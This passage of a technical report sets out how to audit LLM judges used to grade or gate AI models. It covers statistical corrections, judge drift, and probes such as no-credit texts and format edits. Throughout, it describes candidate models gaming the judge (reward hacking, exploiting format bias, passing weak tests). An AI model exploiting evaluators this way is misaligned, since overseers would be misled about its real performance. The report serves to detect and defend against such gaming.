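observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

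true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges.

Suppose the current version writes 1,000 answers, of which 700 are good, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. The next version is no better, but it has learned to game the judge, which lowers the judge's specificity to 0.50 on the new answers. The last column uses the error rates the developer measured on the current version.

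| Version | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Observed rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 665 of 700 | 60 of 300 | 72.5% | 70% |
| New, games the judge | 665 of 700 | 150 of 300 | 81.5% | 82% |

The new version clears an 80% threshold without any real gain. The correction makes the apparent gain larger, because dividing by 0.75 (the sum of sensitivity and specificity, minus 1) turns a 9-point rise into a 12-point one. If the formula used the new specificity of 0.50, it would again give 70%. The correction therefore assumes that the judge's error rates have stayed the same, which an audit needs to check.

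The check requires people to grade some of the new version's answers. In a random sample of 100, about 30 would be bad. The judge would pass about 15 of those, compared with the 6 expected from the old specificity. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

A sample of mostly good answers can't reveal this problem. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that human reviewers often concentrate on fluent or important outputs and leave weaker ones unreviewed. The developer then has few confirmed failures to estimate specificity from.

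Whether the correction changes a decision depends on the threshold. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that the original judge's observed pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 80% and too low when it is above. At 80%, wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out, so an 80% threshold gives the same decision with or without the correction. With a 90% threshold, a version whose true rate was 90% would score only 87.5% without the correction and fail.

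### Three meanings of "false positive"

Developers who take a judge's error rates from a published study should check what total each percentage is based on. In the example, the judge wrongly passes 60 of the current version's answers. That is 20% of the 300 bad answers, 8% of the 725 answers it passed, and 6% of all 1,000 answers. Only the 20% can be subtracted from 100% to get the specificity, but a paper may report any of the three as false positives.

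Mahmoud and colleagues' table comparing possible training judges is an example. For GPT-4o mini on science questions, it lists 75.8% agreement with the reference panel, 19.8% false positives and 4.4% false negatives. The caption labels the last two figures as rates, but the three figures in each row add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they are shares of all verdicts. *Checking the Checkers* repeats the figures for GPT-4o mini without explaining that they are shares.

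If the panel judged half of the science criteria unmet, GPT-4o mini wrongly credited 39.6% of those, so its specificity was 0.60. A developer who mistook 19.8% and 4.4% for the judge's error rates would use a specificity of 0.80 and calculate a true rate of 60% instead of 50%.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The developer estimates sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human grades, which adds to the uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

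variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²·q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate over n answers, θ is the corrected rate, q₁ is the sensitivity and q₀ is the specificity. The sensitivity and specificity are estimated from m₁ good answers and m₀ bad ones that people also graded. Before a small adjustment for limited samples, the 95% interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on each side of θ.

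For the current version, with 1,000 answers and human grades for 100 good and 100 bad ones, the corrected rate is 70% ± 6.3 points. The raw rate would have seemed more precise, at ± 2.8 points. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, the corrected interval would narrow only to ± 5.1 points, and narrowing it further would require more human grades. With these sample sizes, a version needs a corrected rate of about 86% for its whole interval to lie above 80%.

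*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to real data to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper raise similar points. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of points as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known labels, its sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968. The researchers calculated intervals by redrawing the papers and the error rates at random 10,000 times. They list as a limitation that the method assumes the same error rates for all pairs.

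A newer approach, prediction-powered inference, starts from the human grades and uses the judge to refine them:

estimate = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

The weight λ is close to zero for a poor judge, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human grades. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found this approach more precise than the older correction for pass-or-fail verdicts. Lee and colleagues object that the estimate can be biased if the sample differs from the answers under test. A developer can avoid this by drawing the sample at random from the new version's answers.

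Fresh human grades matter even more when comparing two versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Subject | True lead | Judge's raw verdicts | Same correction for both models | Prediction-powered, with human grades for each model |
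|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |

Using one correction for both models made the raw results worse in both subjects. In biology, the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.09 for Gemma and 1.38 for Qwen, where random guessing gives 1. The correction divides by the excess over 1, so it greatly magnifies any difference in how well the judge grades the two models. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true value. In maths, the judge's accuracy did not clearly differ between the models, yet the shared correction still put Gemma behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

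Raw scores from a judge can produce false findings in statistical tests even when the judge agrees closely with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports simulations in which, for many agreement measures, false findings were most common when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a precise judge makes even a small bias statistically significant, whereas a noisier judge's errors would hide it.

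Arawjo's free software, evalstats, applies prediction-powered corrections and requires at least 15 human grades. As a rule of thumb, he considers a judge worth using if its squared correlation with human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Sunkavalli's essay judges, at 0.22–0.31, would fall between these thresholds.

### Why repeated attempts wear out a gate

Developers learn something about the gate each time it blocks a version. They change something, try again and keep whatever raises the score, including changes that only exploit the judge. The judge's specificity on their model's answers can therefore fall with each attempt, even though the judge hasn't changed.

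The closest evidence comes from training. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, trained models to write summaries that a fixed judge would prefer. Over ten checkpoints, the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores fell from 0.84 to 0.61 with GPT-4 as the judge, and from 0.79 to 0.58 with Llama 3 70B. A release team makes far fewer attempts than a training run, but Gallego's searches showed that a model with detailed feedback can find a shortcut within a few attempts.

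The best protection is to keep the gate's judge and criteria separate from those used in development. Engineers can then read the development judge's explanations as often as they like, but learn only whether a version passed the gate. The gate's rubrics should have the same aims but different test items and wording. Knowing only that a version was blocked doesn't help engineers fix a real fault, so someone outside the team should read the failed answers and describe the problem in general terms.

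It also matters when developers write the tests. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification of which alignment evaluations it had built after training. Those evaluations can't have influenced that model's training, but they may influence the next model's.

Limiting the number of attempts keeps the test items useful for longer. A company could allow three attempts per release and then replace the items. An attempt that engineers withdraw after seeing the score should still count, because they have already learned from it.

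A second judge from another model family can expose gaming even if it is no more accurate than the first. In the worked example, the pass rate under the first judge rises by 9 points. If the pass rate under the second judge stays the same, the new version is probably exploiting the first judge. If it rises too, the improvement is more likely to be real, but not certain, because leading judges share many errors.

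### Running code before asking the judge

Ordinary code should check whatever it can before an answer goes to the judge. A program can confirm that generated code runs, that a total is correct or that a cited document exists, and persuasive wording in the answer can't change the result.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, June 2026) shows how much a judge can miss without such a check. It examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix bugs in real software and test programs check the fixes. In 14 of the tasks, the tests accepted a wrong fix.

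Rajan then tried to repair 11 weak tasks. A language model wrote additional tests meant to reject the wrong fixes, and an LLM judge decided whether they would. According to the judge, this repaired 10 of the 11 tasks. But when Rajan ran the new tests on the known correct solutions, 65 of the 105 new tests rejected them. Only three repaired tasks passed this check. When the model could try again after each failed test, nine passed.

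One faulty test expected a function to turn HTML codes into ordinary characters, when the function does the reverse. The judge had reasoned sensibly about what such tests should check, but it had not run them. A release gate has the same weakness if its judge approves a chatbot's code by reading it alone.

The 14 weak tasks also suggest that deterministic checks can be gamed. Across 134 entries on the benchmark's public record, success rates averaged 14 points higher on the weak tasks than on the others, after adjusting for human developers' difficulty ratings. Some of that gap may have other causes, because all 14 tasks came from two of the benchmark's 12 software projects. Even so, a gate's code checks need to be tested with no-credit probes as much as its judge does.

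### Does the gain survive a change of format?

Akter and colleagues' Evaluator Stress Test looks for gaming by changing features that a judge may wrongly reward. For each answer, software makes five copies with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. It also makes five copies that keep the format but paraphrase or condense the content. If F is the average fall in score after the format changes and C the average fall after the content changes, the test calculates

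F / (F + C)

and flags the answer if the result exceeds a threshold. The researchers chose the threshold using answers that people had labelled as gamed or not.

In one of the paper's examples, a clear and concise summary has an F of 0.08 and a C of 0.15, which gives 0.35. A repetitive summary full of headings and bullet points has an F of 0.31 and a C of −0.12, because changing its content raised the score. The formula then gives 1.63, outside the paper's stated range of 0 to 1, so it needs a rule for negative values of C. Paraphrasing is also an odd way to test content, because a good judge should give a faithful paraphrase almost the same score, which makes C small even for honest answers. Deleting a required fact would be a better test.

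On 1,200 human-labelled cases, 17.1% of which were gamed, the full detection system had a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%. Out of 1,000 such cases, it would flag about 181, including 134 gamed ones, and miss another 37 gamed cases. When attackers knew how the system worked, its precision fell to 65.9%.

The stress test accounts for only part of the system's performance. The system also tracks the judge's correlation with human scores and checks for invalid reasoning, and removing the stress test lowered its F1 only from 0.73 to 0.69. The paper also reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7% in games and simulated robotics, but these figures are weak evidence for the stress test. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), by the same team, had already reported them for a set of six detectors that did not include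 the stress test.

A release team can test the new version's lead over the old one by removing headings, self-praise and repetition from both versions' answers and having the judge grade them again. If a 9-point lead shrinks to 1 point, most of it came from presentation. This test detects only the exploits that someone has thought to remove, and it needs the same checks as any other probe, because some of what it removes, such as a heading, may help the reader.

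### Choosing cases for human review

People can't review every answer, so the gate needs a way to find the doubtful ones. Asking the judges how sure they were failed to do this in *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, October 2026). Epstein borrowed methods from wargames, in which an umpire decides whether a player's move succeeds, often with no right answer to consult.

The study used 378 moves from nine games. For each move, the umpire set the number that a 20-sided die had to reach. In the original games, this number came from a rulebook. In the replays, a judge either adjusted the rulebook's number or set its own. Epstein kept the rolls fixed, so only a different ruling could change an outcome. The table shows how many outcomes changed when the same judge ruled again.

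| Judge | Adjusts the rulebook's number | Sets its own number |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Judges with a fixed starting point should vary less, as they did here, but the size of the difference is useful to know. Replacing one judge with the other changed the outcome only about 3 percentage points more often than running the same judge twice, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference.

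Epstein also measured how much of the variation in a move's chance of success came from each source. The move accounted for 34.0%, the choice of judge for 1.0%, the method for 0.2%, and the combination of judge and method for 5.6%. The remaining 59.2% had no identified source and included the judges' inconsistency.

The judge's 1.0% share means neither judge was much more generous than the other on average, but they could still disagree about which moves should succeed. A panel of four judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, 24 in the players' favour and 16 against, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. Two judges can therefore report similar pass rates for a new version while passing different answers. A release team should compare their verdicts item by item, especially on safety questions.

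Epstein recommends that code score everything it can check and that evaluators state how much of the total score the judge controls. If the judge controls 15 points out of 100, replacing it can't move the score by more than 15 points, though that may still be enough to change whether a version meets the threshold.

For each move, Epstein recorded a confidence band, the gap between the panel's most and least generous estimates. The panel reversed the rulebook's outcome about equally often whatever the band's width (9.1% of moves with a narrow band, 10.9% with a medium one and 10.5% with a wide one), although Epstein had expected more reversals where the band was wide. The judges could also answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. The study did not test rubric grading, and it had no correct answers, so a reversal was not necessarily a mistake. Still, a release team should test a panel's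 spread or a judge's stated confidence before relying on it.

Human grades make that test possible. In Deng and colleagues' study, disagreement between repeated grades did help find doubtful ones. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human-labelled answers to set a cut-off for the judge's uncertainty. Among the answers the judge grades, this keeps the error rate below a chosen limit with high probability. When the judge's uncertainty is above the cut-off, the judge searches the web for more information. If it is still too uncertain, a person decides.

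The limit holds only for answers like the labelled ones. A version that games the judge may produce bad answers that the judge passes with confidence above the cut-off, so no person would see them. Reviewers should therefore also grade a random sample of the answers that passed above the cut-off.

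## What an audit of the judge does and does not establish

The audit below combines the tests described so far. Suppose a company has a rubric judge and 200 representative items, each with a question, an answer and a rubric. The audit then takes 7,400 calls to the judge. It uses nine harmless and five damaging edits, the same numbers Hassell and colleagues used in their audit of DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

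| Step | Calls | What a pass supports | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade all 200 items five times | 1,000 | Resubmitting the same answer rarely changes its grade | Whether the grades are right |
| Make nine kinds of harmless edit to each item | 1,800 | These edits rarely change the grade | Whether other harmless edits do |
| Damage each answer in five ways | 1,000 | The judge notices these kinds of damage | Whether it notices subtler faults |
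| Submit ten no-credit texts for each question | 2,000 | These texts earn nothing on these questions | Whether another text would |
| Have a model write 16 answers to each of 100 questions, and keep the judge's favourite | 1,600 | Picking the best of 16 ordinary answers mostly selects for quality | Whether more tries, another model or training would expose a weakness |

The company should set the pass marks before the audit's first call to the judge. By then it should also have compared the judge's grades with human graders' grades, because a judge can give the same grade after every edit and still be wrong.

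The repeats come first because they provide the baseline for the edits. The no-credit texts come before the search because any fix creates a new judge. If the judge gives marks for a blank answer, the company should fix that and repeat the cheap steps before it pays for the search.

The 7,400 calls don't include writing and checking the probes or the reference panel's grading. In the last step, a panel of three would grade two answers to each question, the one the judge rated highest and one chosen at random, which adds 600 calls to more expensive models.

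An audit of this size gives only rough figures for any single probe. If one kind of edit changes 10 grades out of 200, the 95% interval is about 3% to 9%. The search can also miss rare tricks. A trick that appears in one answer in 1,000 has an 80% chance of turning up among the 1,600 answers, but one that appears in one answer in 10,000 has only a 15% chance.

### How much a clean result proves

One exploit that works repeatedly is enough to show that a judge configuration can be gamed. The auditor should reproduce it several times, since a single undeserved pass may be an ordinary flip. No number of failed exploits can prove the opposite. If n independent probes all fail, the highest success rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

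p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 102 probes, this upper bound is 2.9%. If the true rate were that high, a candidate with 64 independent tries would succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − 0.029)^64, or about 85%. To bring that probability down to 5%, the auditor would need about 3,700 clean probes, or roughly 58 per try.

The audit's 2,000 no-credit calls are weaker evidence about that number than their count suggests, because they use only ten texts, and a text that fools a judge on one question often fools it on many others. A clean result would put the rate below 0.15% if the calls were independent, but the upper bound is 26% if each text counts as one trial. Even the 26% bound assumes that the auditor drew the ten texts at random from everything a candidate might try. Auditors tend to pick known attacks instead, and a set of mild ones can miss an exploit that wins most of the time, as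 happened with AlpacaEval's judge.

The bound therefore covers only the kinds of probe used in the audit. An auditor who tried blank answers, self-praise and direct instructions has no estimate for answers that include forged pieces of the grading prompt.

When the question is how often a judge gives false credit, a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for tests of whether AI models produce harmful output, and the same arithmetic applies to false credit. Suppose an auditor runs 520 independent probes to find out whether a judge's false-credit rate is 0.2% or 0.1%. A clean result is 1.7 times as likely under the lower rate. Exactly one false credit is only 1.2 times as likely under the higher rate, so it shifts the odds less.

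For rarer failures, a single false credit is stronger evidence than a clean result. With 520 probes and candidate rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one false credit shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5, and a clean result shifts them by only 1.3. If the higher rate is still twice the lower, the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13%. Kaur also reports that when the higher rate is 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure. But both results then favour the lower rate, because a 1% rate would be expected to produce about five failures.

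The average rate matters most when candidates get undeserved passes by accident. A candidate that has learned an exploit can use it every time, so the relevant number is then that exploit's success rate.

Kaur's analysis also suggests how to allocate audit effort. Suppose a search would break 90% of weak judges but only 10% of robust ones. One failed search multiplies the odds that the judge is robust by nine. If each probe had a 0.1% chance of fooling a weak judge and a 0.05% chance of fooling a robust one, about 4,400 probes would have to fail, with none succeeding, to give the same evidence. An auditor can test a search by first running it on a judge with a known weakness. If the search misses that weakness, its failure to break the new judge is only weak evidence that the new judge is robust.

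### Passing one test and missing another

A judge that passes one step of an audit may fail the next. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, first posted in June 2026 and since expanded) tested this with judges that compare two answers. A light sensor's dark current is the signal it produces without light. The paper uses the term for a judge picking a winner between two identical answers.

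The audit used 102 items from RewardBench 2, a public set of answer pairs in which one answer is labelled as better. Each judge compared the better answer with an exact copy of that answer, where the right verdict is a tie, and then with the worse answer. The judges worked under a neutral prompt and a strict one, which included instructions to choose a winner only if it had a material advantage. To pass, a judge needed a 95% upper bound of at most 5% on how often it chose a winner between identical answers, and a 95% lower bound of at least 75% on how often it picked the better answer when the two differed.

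| Judge | Prompt | Picked a winner between identical answers (upper bound) | Picked the better answer (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 (2.9%) | 82.4% (77.9%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 (2.9%) | 58.8% (53.9%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 (2.9%) | 87.3% (83.3%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 of 102 (2.9%) | 79.4% (74.5%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 of 102 (6.0%) | 89.2% (85.3%) |
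| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 of 102 (2.9%) | 86.8% (82.4%) |

Under the strict prompt, both Qwen judges were perfect on identical answers but did not meet the threshold for picking the better answer. Under the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b met the threshold for picking the better answer but not the one for identical answers. Two of these three failures were narrow. gpt-oss-120b made two errors in 102 items, which is too small a sample to rule out a true error rate above 5% but does not show that the rate is that high.

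Qwen2.5-32B's low score under the strict prompt also needs interpretation, because the researchers counted ties as failures. Over 204 comparisons, the strict prompt cut its wrong choices from 35 to 16 but raised its ties from 1 to 67. By these counts, the strict prompt is better if a wrong verdict is more than about three and a half times as bad as a tie. That could be true if ties go to a human grader, but not if the system must choose an answer every time.

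A judge can also pass overall and still do poorly on one kind of item. Usami and colleagues then tested another judge, Qwen3.5-35B, on 485 new items, and it passed both tests with both prompts. With the strict prompt, it picked the better answer in 773 of 970 comparisons (80%). But in the subset that tests whether answers follow precise instructions, it picked the better answer in only 58 of 154 (38%), compared with 88% on everything else. A company that wanted a judge for this kind of instruction and relied on the overall figure would have greatly overestimated the judge's accuracy.

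The opposite mistake is to average results that should be reported separately. Llama 3.1 8B called a tie on all 40 pairs of identical ordinary answers, but picked a winner in all 80 pairs where both answers were blank. Overall, it picked a winner in 67% of pairs, which describes neither case. If the grading software rejects blank answers before they reach the judge, only the ordinary pairs matter.

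For a judge that grades answers one at a time, the repeated grades stand in for the identical pairs, and the damaged answers stand in for the worse ones. A company needs both results for each kind of question it cares about. It still needs the later steps, because judges that agree well on ordinary answers can be easy to game.

### When to repeat the audit

A judge that stays the same can become less accurate if the answers it grades change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift. Singh, Xu and colleagues simulated it with maths problems in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges* (2025). They trained three open models as judges, using three methods for each. The training answers came from older models that solved about a quarter of the problems, and the test answers came from stronger models that solved nearly half. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same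 model. The judge saw the pair in both orders and had to pick the right answer each time.

All nine judges did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. When trained on the stronger models' answers instead, all nine became more accurate on such answers, by up to 7.6 points.

Outdated training data is probably not the whole explanation. Before any training as judges, the same three models also did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on the stronger models' answers. Better models may make mistakes that are harder to spot. If so, a company that prompts a general-purpose model to act as a judge has the same problem, and its audit becomes less relevant each time the candidate model improves.

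In nearly every case, the nine judges also did worse on questions that had not appeared in their training. One judge's accuracy fell from 81% to 71%. An audit should therefore use questions that nobody used to build or tune the judge.

Changes to the judge itself can be more abrupt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Mistral Small 3.2, the update to 3.1, gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which made its scores nearly useless. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and its lists of defects still separated good proposals from bad ones. The update also replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%, but that was only 14 percentage points more than rescoring with an unchanged version replaced, so the old judge had also been a poor guide to the ranking.

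Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before switching to a new version of the judge, using a fixed set of anchor items that includes known good and bad ones. If the new version gives most items the same score, the company should not use it. If the order of the items has changed, the company should rescore old work or keep the old version. If only the general level of the scores has moved, it can calibrate them. In a test on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the result indicated calibration, which later helped. But the check underestimated the change, since 12.5% of the anchors moved across the decision threshold compared with 33% of a larger set.

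Anchors also help identify why scores drift. *Who Drifted* (2026) describes a monitor that mixes old anchor answers with the new answers the judge grades. Since the anchor answers never change, a shift in their scores suggests that the judge has changed. If only the scores of new answers shift, the cause is the candidate or the questions.

Together, these findings suggest the following schedule:

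| What has changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Any part of the judge configuration | The anchor check, then the whole audit if the new judge passes |
| The model behind the candidate, or the kind of question | Human grades on new answers, the damaging edits and the search |
| The candidate, after several rounds of selection by this judge | The search and new no-credit texts, plus a second judge |
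| Nothing that anyone knows of | Human grades on a regular sample |

For the last row, *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company that has people grade about 300 of its system's outputs every week, with extra weight on new material. During a large live trial, the judge stayed within the range of human disagreement every week, so the company never had to retune it. A random sample of 300 would usually reveal a fall in agreement from 90% to 85%, but most of the declines in Singh and colleagues' study were smaller. Detecting a fall of 2.5 points would require pooling about four weeks of samples.

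### What no audit of the judge can show

Even a complete and recent audit leaves five things unproven:

- That the rubric captures what matters. Every step takes the rubric as its standard.
- That a particular candidate did not cheat. The probes test the judge, and only the candidate's own answers can show what the candidate did. For the same reason, a failed audit is not evidence against any candidate.
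- That a stronger optimiser, such as a training run or a more capable model, would fail.
- That the next version of the judge will behave the same way. The collapse of Mistral's scores came with a minor update to a model of the same size.
- That the models which wrote and checked the probes were right.

People can check some of the probes by hand. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (Gozel, 2026) shows how to do this for tests of program code. Gozel wrote 16 deliberately broken programs and found that the hidden tests caught 15 of them. Gozel also compared each test with the task description and found two that checked for something the description did not require. Rescoring the stored programs without those two tests did not change the number of undetected failures.

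### Does gameability matter when nobody is cheating?

Many teams use a judge only to compare versions of their own system, and nobody on the team wants to game it. People disagree about how much these teams need to worry about exploits.

One side holds that average accuracy is enough for such comparisons. If a judge scores every version 5 points too high, the error cancels when the team subtracts one score from another. Random errors in the average shrink as the number of items grows. In *LLMEval-Fair* (2025), three judges from different companies scored the same 1,300 answers and ranked the models similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.847. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated its judge's grading ten times on 200 items per task. The noise was small enough to distinguish strong models from weak ones, but not models ranked next to each other.

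Zhang and Yang found some direct evidence for this side. Proposals revised over six rounds to score higher with one judge gained no detectable advantage specific to that judge, but the test was small and could rule out only moderate or large effects.

The argument also depends on having a suitable judge. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare nine models on 4,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The judges' agreement with the users' ranking of the models ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Users had a clear preference in 23 pairs of models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each matched that preference on 22, with only 25 verdicts per pair, while eight of the 23 pairs needed 50 or more human votes for a stable result. GPT-6 Luna reached a clear conclusion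 on 14 pairs and agreed with users on seven of them.

Han and Kim warn that agreement between two judges doesn't show whether either is well aligned with people. That is true of a single comparison, but many comparisons give a team a clue, because Luna and Haiku reached the same clear conclusion on only eight of the 23 pairs, while Haiku and Flash-Lite did so on all 23. These results measure the taste of the site's users, so a low score doesn't prove that a judge's verdicts were wrong.

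The other side replies that selecting for high scores finds a judge's weaknesses even when nobody is looking for them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that picking the highest-scoring of several answers just once can exploit a scorer, even if no model is trained. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic loop that improved an agent's instructions found its judge's sensitivity to certain keywords, although nothing in the loop's history pointed to them. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) predicts that, over time, judges of search results will agree less and less with people as developers build similar models into the search systems. Gallego's searches also support this side, although they did not use an LLM judge.

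Gozel's main experiment produced striking results that need careful interpretation. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight small programs in each of 12 rounds, and the best two from each round served as examples for the next. Half of the score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, the judge in a popular evaluation tool run with its recommended settings. On one task, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. The judge had found the faulty line in the winning program and praised it.

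Two of the four tasks showed no such gap, and on another the programs were fully correct by the last round. On the task with the worst results, the gap was present from the first round, so the error did not originate in selection. Opus 4.8 shared the misunderstanding, since it solved the task itself in only one of three attempts, and selection then kept the wrong programs. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model that solved the task every time, accepted only 4 of 96 faulty programs. Where code can check the answers, an auditor can therefore learn a lot by having the judge solve the tasks itself, which took Gozel 12 calls per judge.

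The two sides are mostly right about different uses, which differ in whether the judge's grades helped to choose the work it is now grading. If a team built two versions without using the judge's grades and compares them once on many items, a well-aligned judge's averages are good enough to reveal a large difference and to choose which versions to send for human evaluation. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) recommends that second role for such judges. Even then, the team should check that the judge is about equally accurate on both versions, since unequal accuracy distorted Fiedler's biology comparison.

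If the team has kept 20 prompt edits because each one raised the score, the argument from averages no longer applies. The edits may have increased the judge's error on one version but not the other, so the errors don't cancel. The same is true when a system shows users the best of several answers, when a release gate allows retries, or when the judge's scores are used for training. A student's mark also needs the stricter standard. A team unsure which case it is in can regrade both versions with a judge that wasn't used to choose them.

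### What an audit report should state

Existing guidelines cover part of what readers need. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format for reporting AI evaluations that includes the judge's model, prompt and configuration, how the developers tested its reliability, and how they treated refusals and malformed replies. Usami and colleagues, for example, published no scores for one judge because 211 of its 612 replies broke the required format. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers authors and reviewers a checklist for experiments that rely on LLM judges.

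An audit for gameability should also report:

- the use the company has in mind for the judge, and the pass marks it set in advance
- where the items came from, and whether anyone had used them to tune the judge
- the counts behind every percentage, for each probe and each important subset, next to the baseline flip rate
- the text of the probes, who or what wrote and checked them, and how many people reviewed
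- which model ran the search, how many tries it had, what feedback it received and which panel graded the results
- every exploit that worked, including those the company has since fixed
- the kinds of attack that nobody tried
- the changes that would make the audit out of date.

The report should include exploits the company has fixed, because they affect what the final clean result means. If the company repaired the judge after each failure and reran the same probes, the last run shows only that the repairs worked on those probes. The company needs new probes to estimate how the repaired judge handles anything else.

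Usami and colleagues warn that an audit can lend false authority to automated grading if people mistake it for certification. Precise wording helps prevent this. No audit can show that a judge is simply "robust", so a company whose audit found no failures could instead write: "None of our ten no-credit texts earned marks on any of the 200 questions. We did not test forged grading prompts or train a model against the judge. These results apply to the configuration of 1 December and to answers from our current model."
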